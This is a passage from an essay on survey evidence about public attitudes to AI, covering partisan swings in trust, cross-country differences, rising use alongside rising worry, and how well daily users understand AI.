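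Political differences are smaller than one might expect, and they can reverse. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. In between, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to President Trump, who favours rapid AI development. Opinions that change this easily are unlikely to rest on deep feelings about superior minds.

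Religion is harder to assess because none of these pollsters reported separate figures for believers and unbelievers. Among people who hadn't been told that the pope's statement was his, 83% agreed with it, so the idea appeals well beyond his church.

Views of AI vary widely between countries. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across the 25 countries surveyed. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

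Americans are among the most worried people in the world, so their answers are a poor guide to how humanity as a whole feels. The contrast between Asia and the West may be exaggerated, since online samples in countries such as China and Indonesia tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population. The surveys also asked about AI in products and daily life, so someone in Indonesia who likes a translation app may still hate the idea of a machine governing the country.

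### Using AI while worrying about it

More people have tried AI, but their opinion of it has not improved. According to Rutgers, the share of American adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share who had used AI to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

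Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that regular use of AI may have fallen. Researchers interviewed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, and most took part both times. The share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it rose from 16% to 21%. Summer holidays may explain part of this, because the fall was steepest among people under 30, but daily use fell in every age group. Rutgers counted everyone who had ever used an AI tool, so its figure should keep rising even if many people try a chatbot once and give up.

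People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because less worried people use it more. But Rutgers found that daily users were almost as likely to be worried about AI as adults overall (48% compared with half).

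In a Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that people adopt it because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Grundke's participants were also willing to work with a machine they found threatening.

People also view AI's effects on themselves more favorably than its effects on society. ABC News reports that 50% of Americans say AI is good for them personally, but only 42% say it is good for society. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, about 49% thought AI was very risky for society, compared with 24% who thought it was very risky for themselves. Many of them may be underestimating their own risk, as smokers often do. But a person can also consistently like AI for herself and want society to have less of it. If she gave up her chatbot, she would lose its help without making superintelligence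 any less likely, so she could reasonably use it every day and still vote for a ban.

She can also ignore the AI's advice, close the window and make the final decision herself, which might not be possible with a superintelligence. Her willingness to use AI this way is some evidence that she can live with a machine that knows more than she does, but almost no evidence that she could live under one she couldn't dismiss.

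Daily users of AI are more confident than other people that they understand it, but this confidence seems misplaced. In a Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the public as a whole got 48%, about the same as random guessing.
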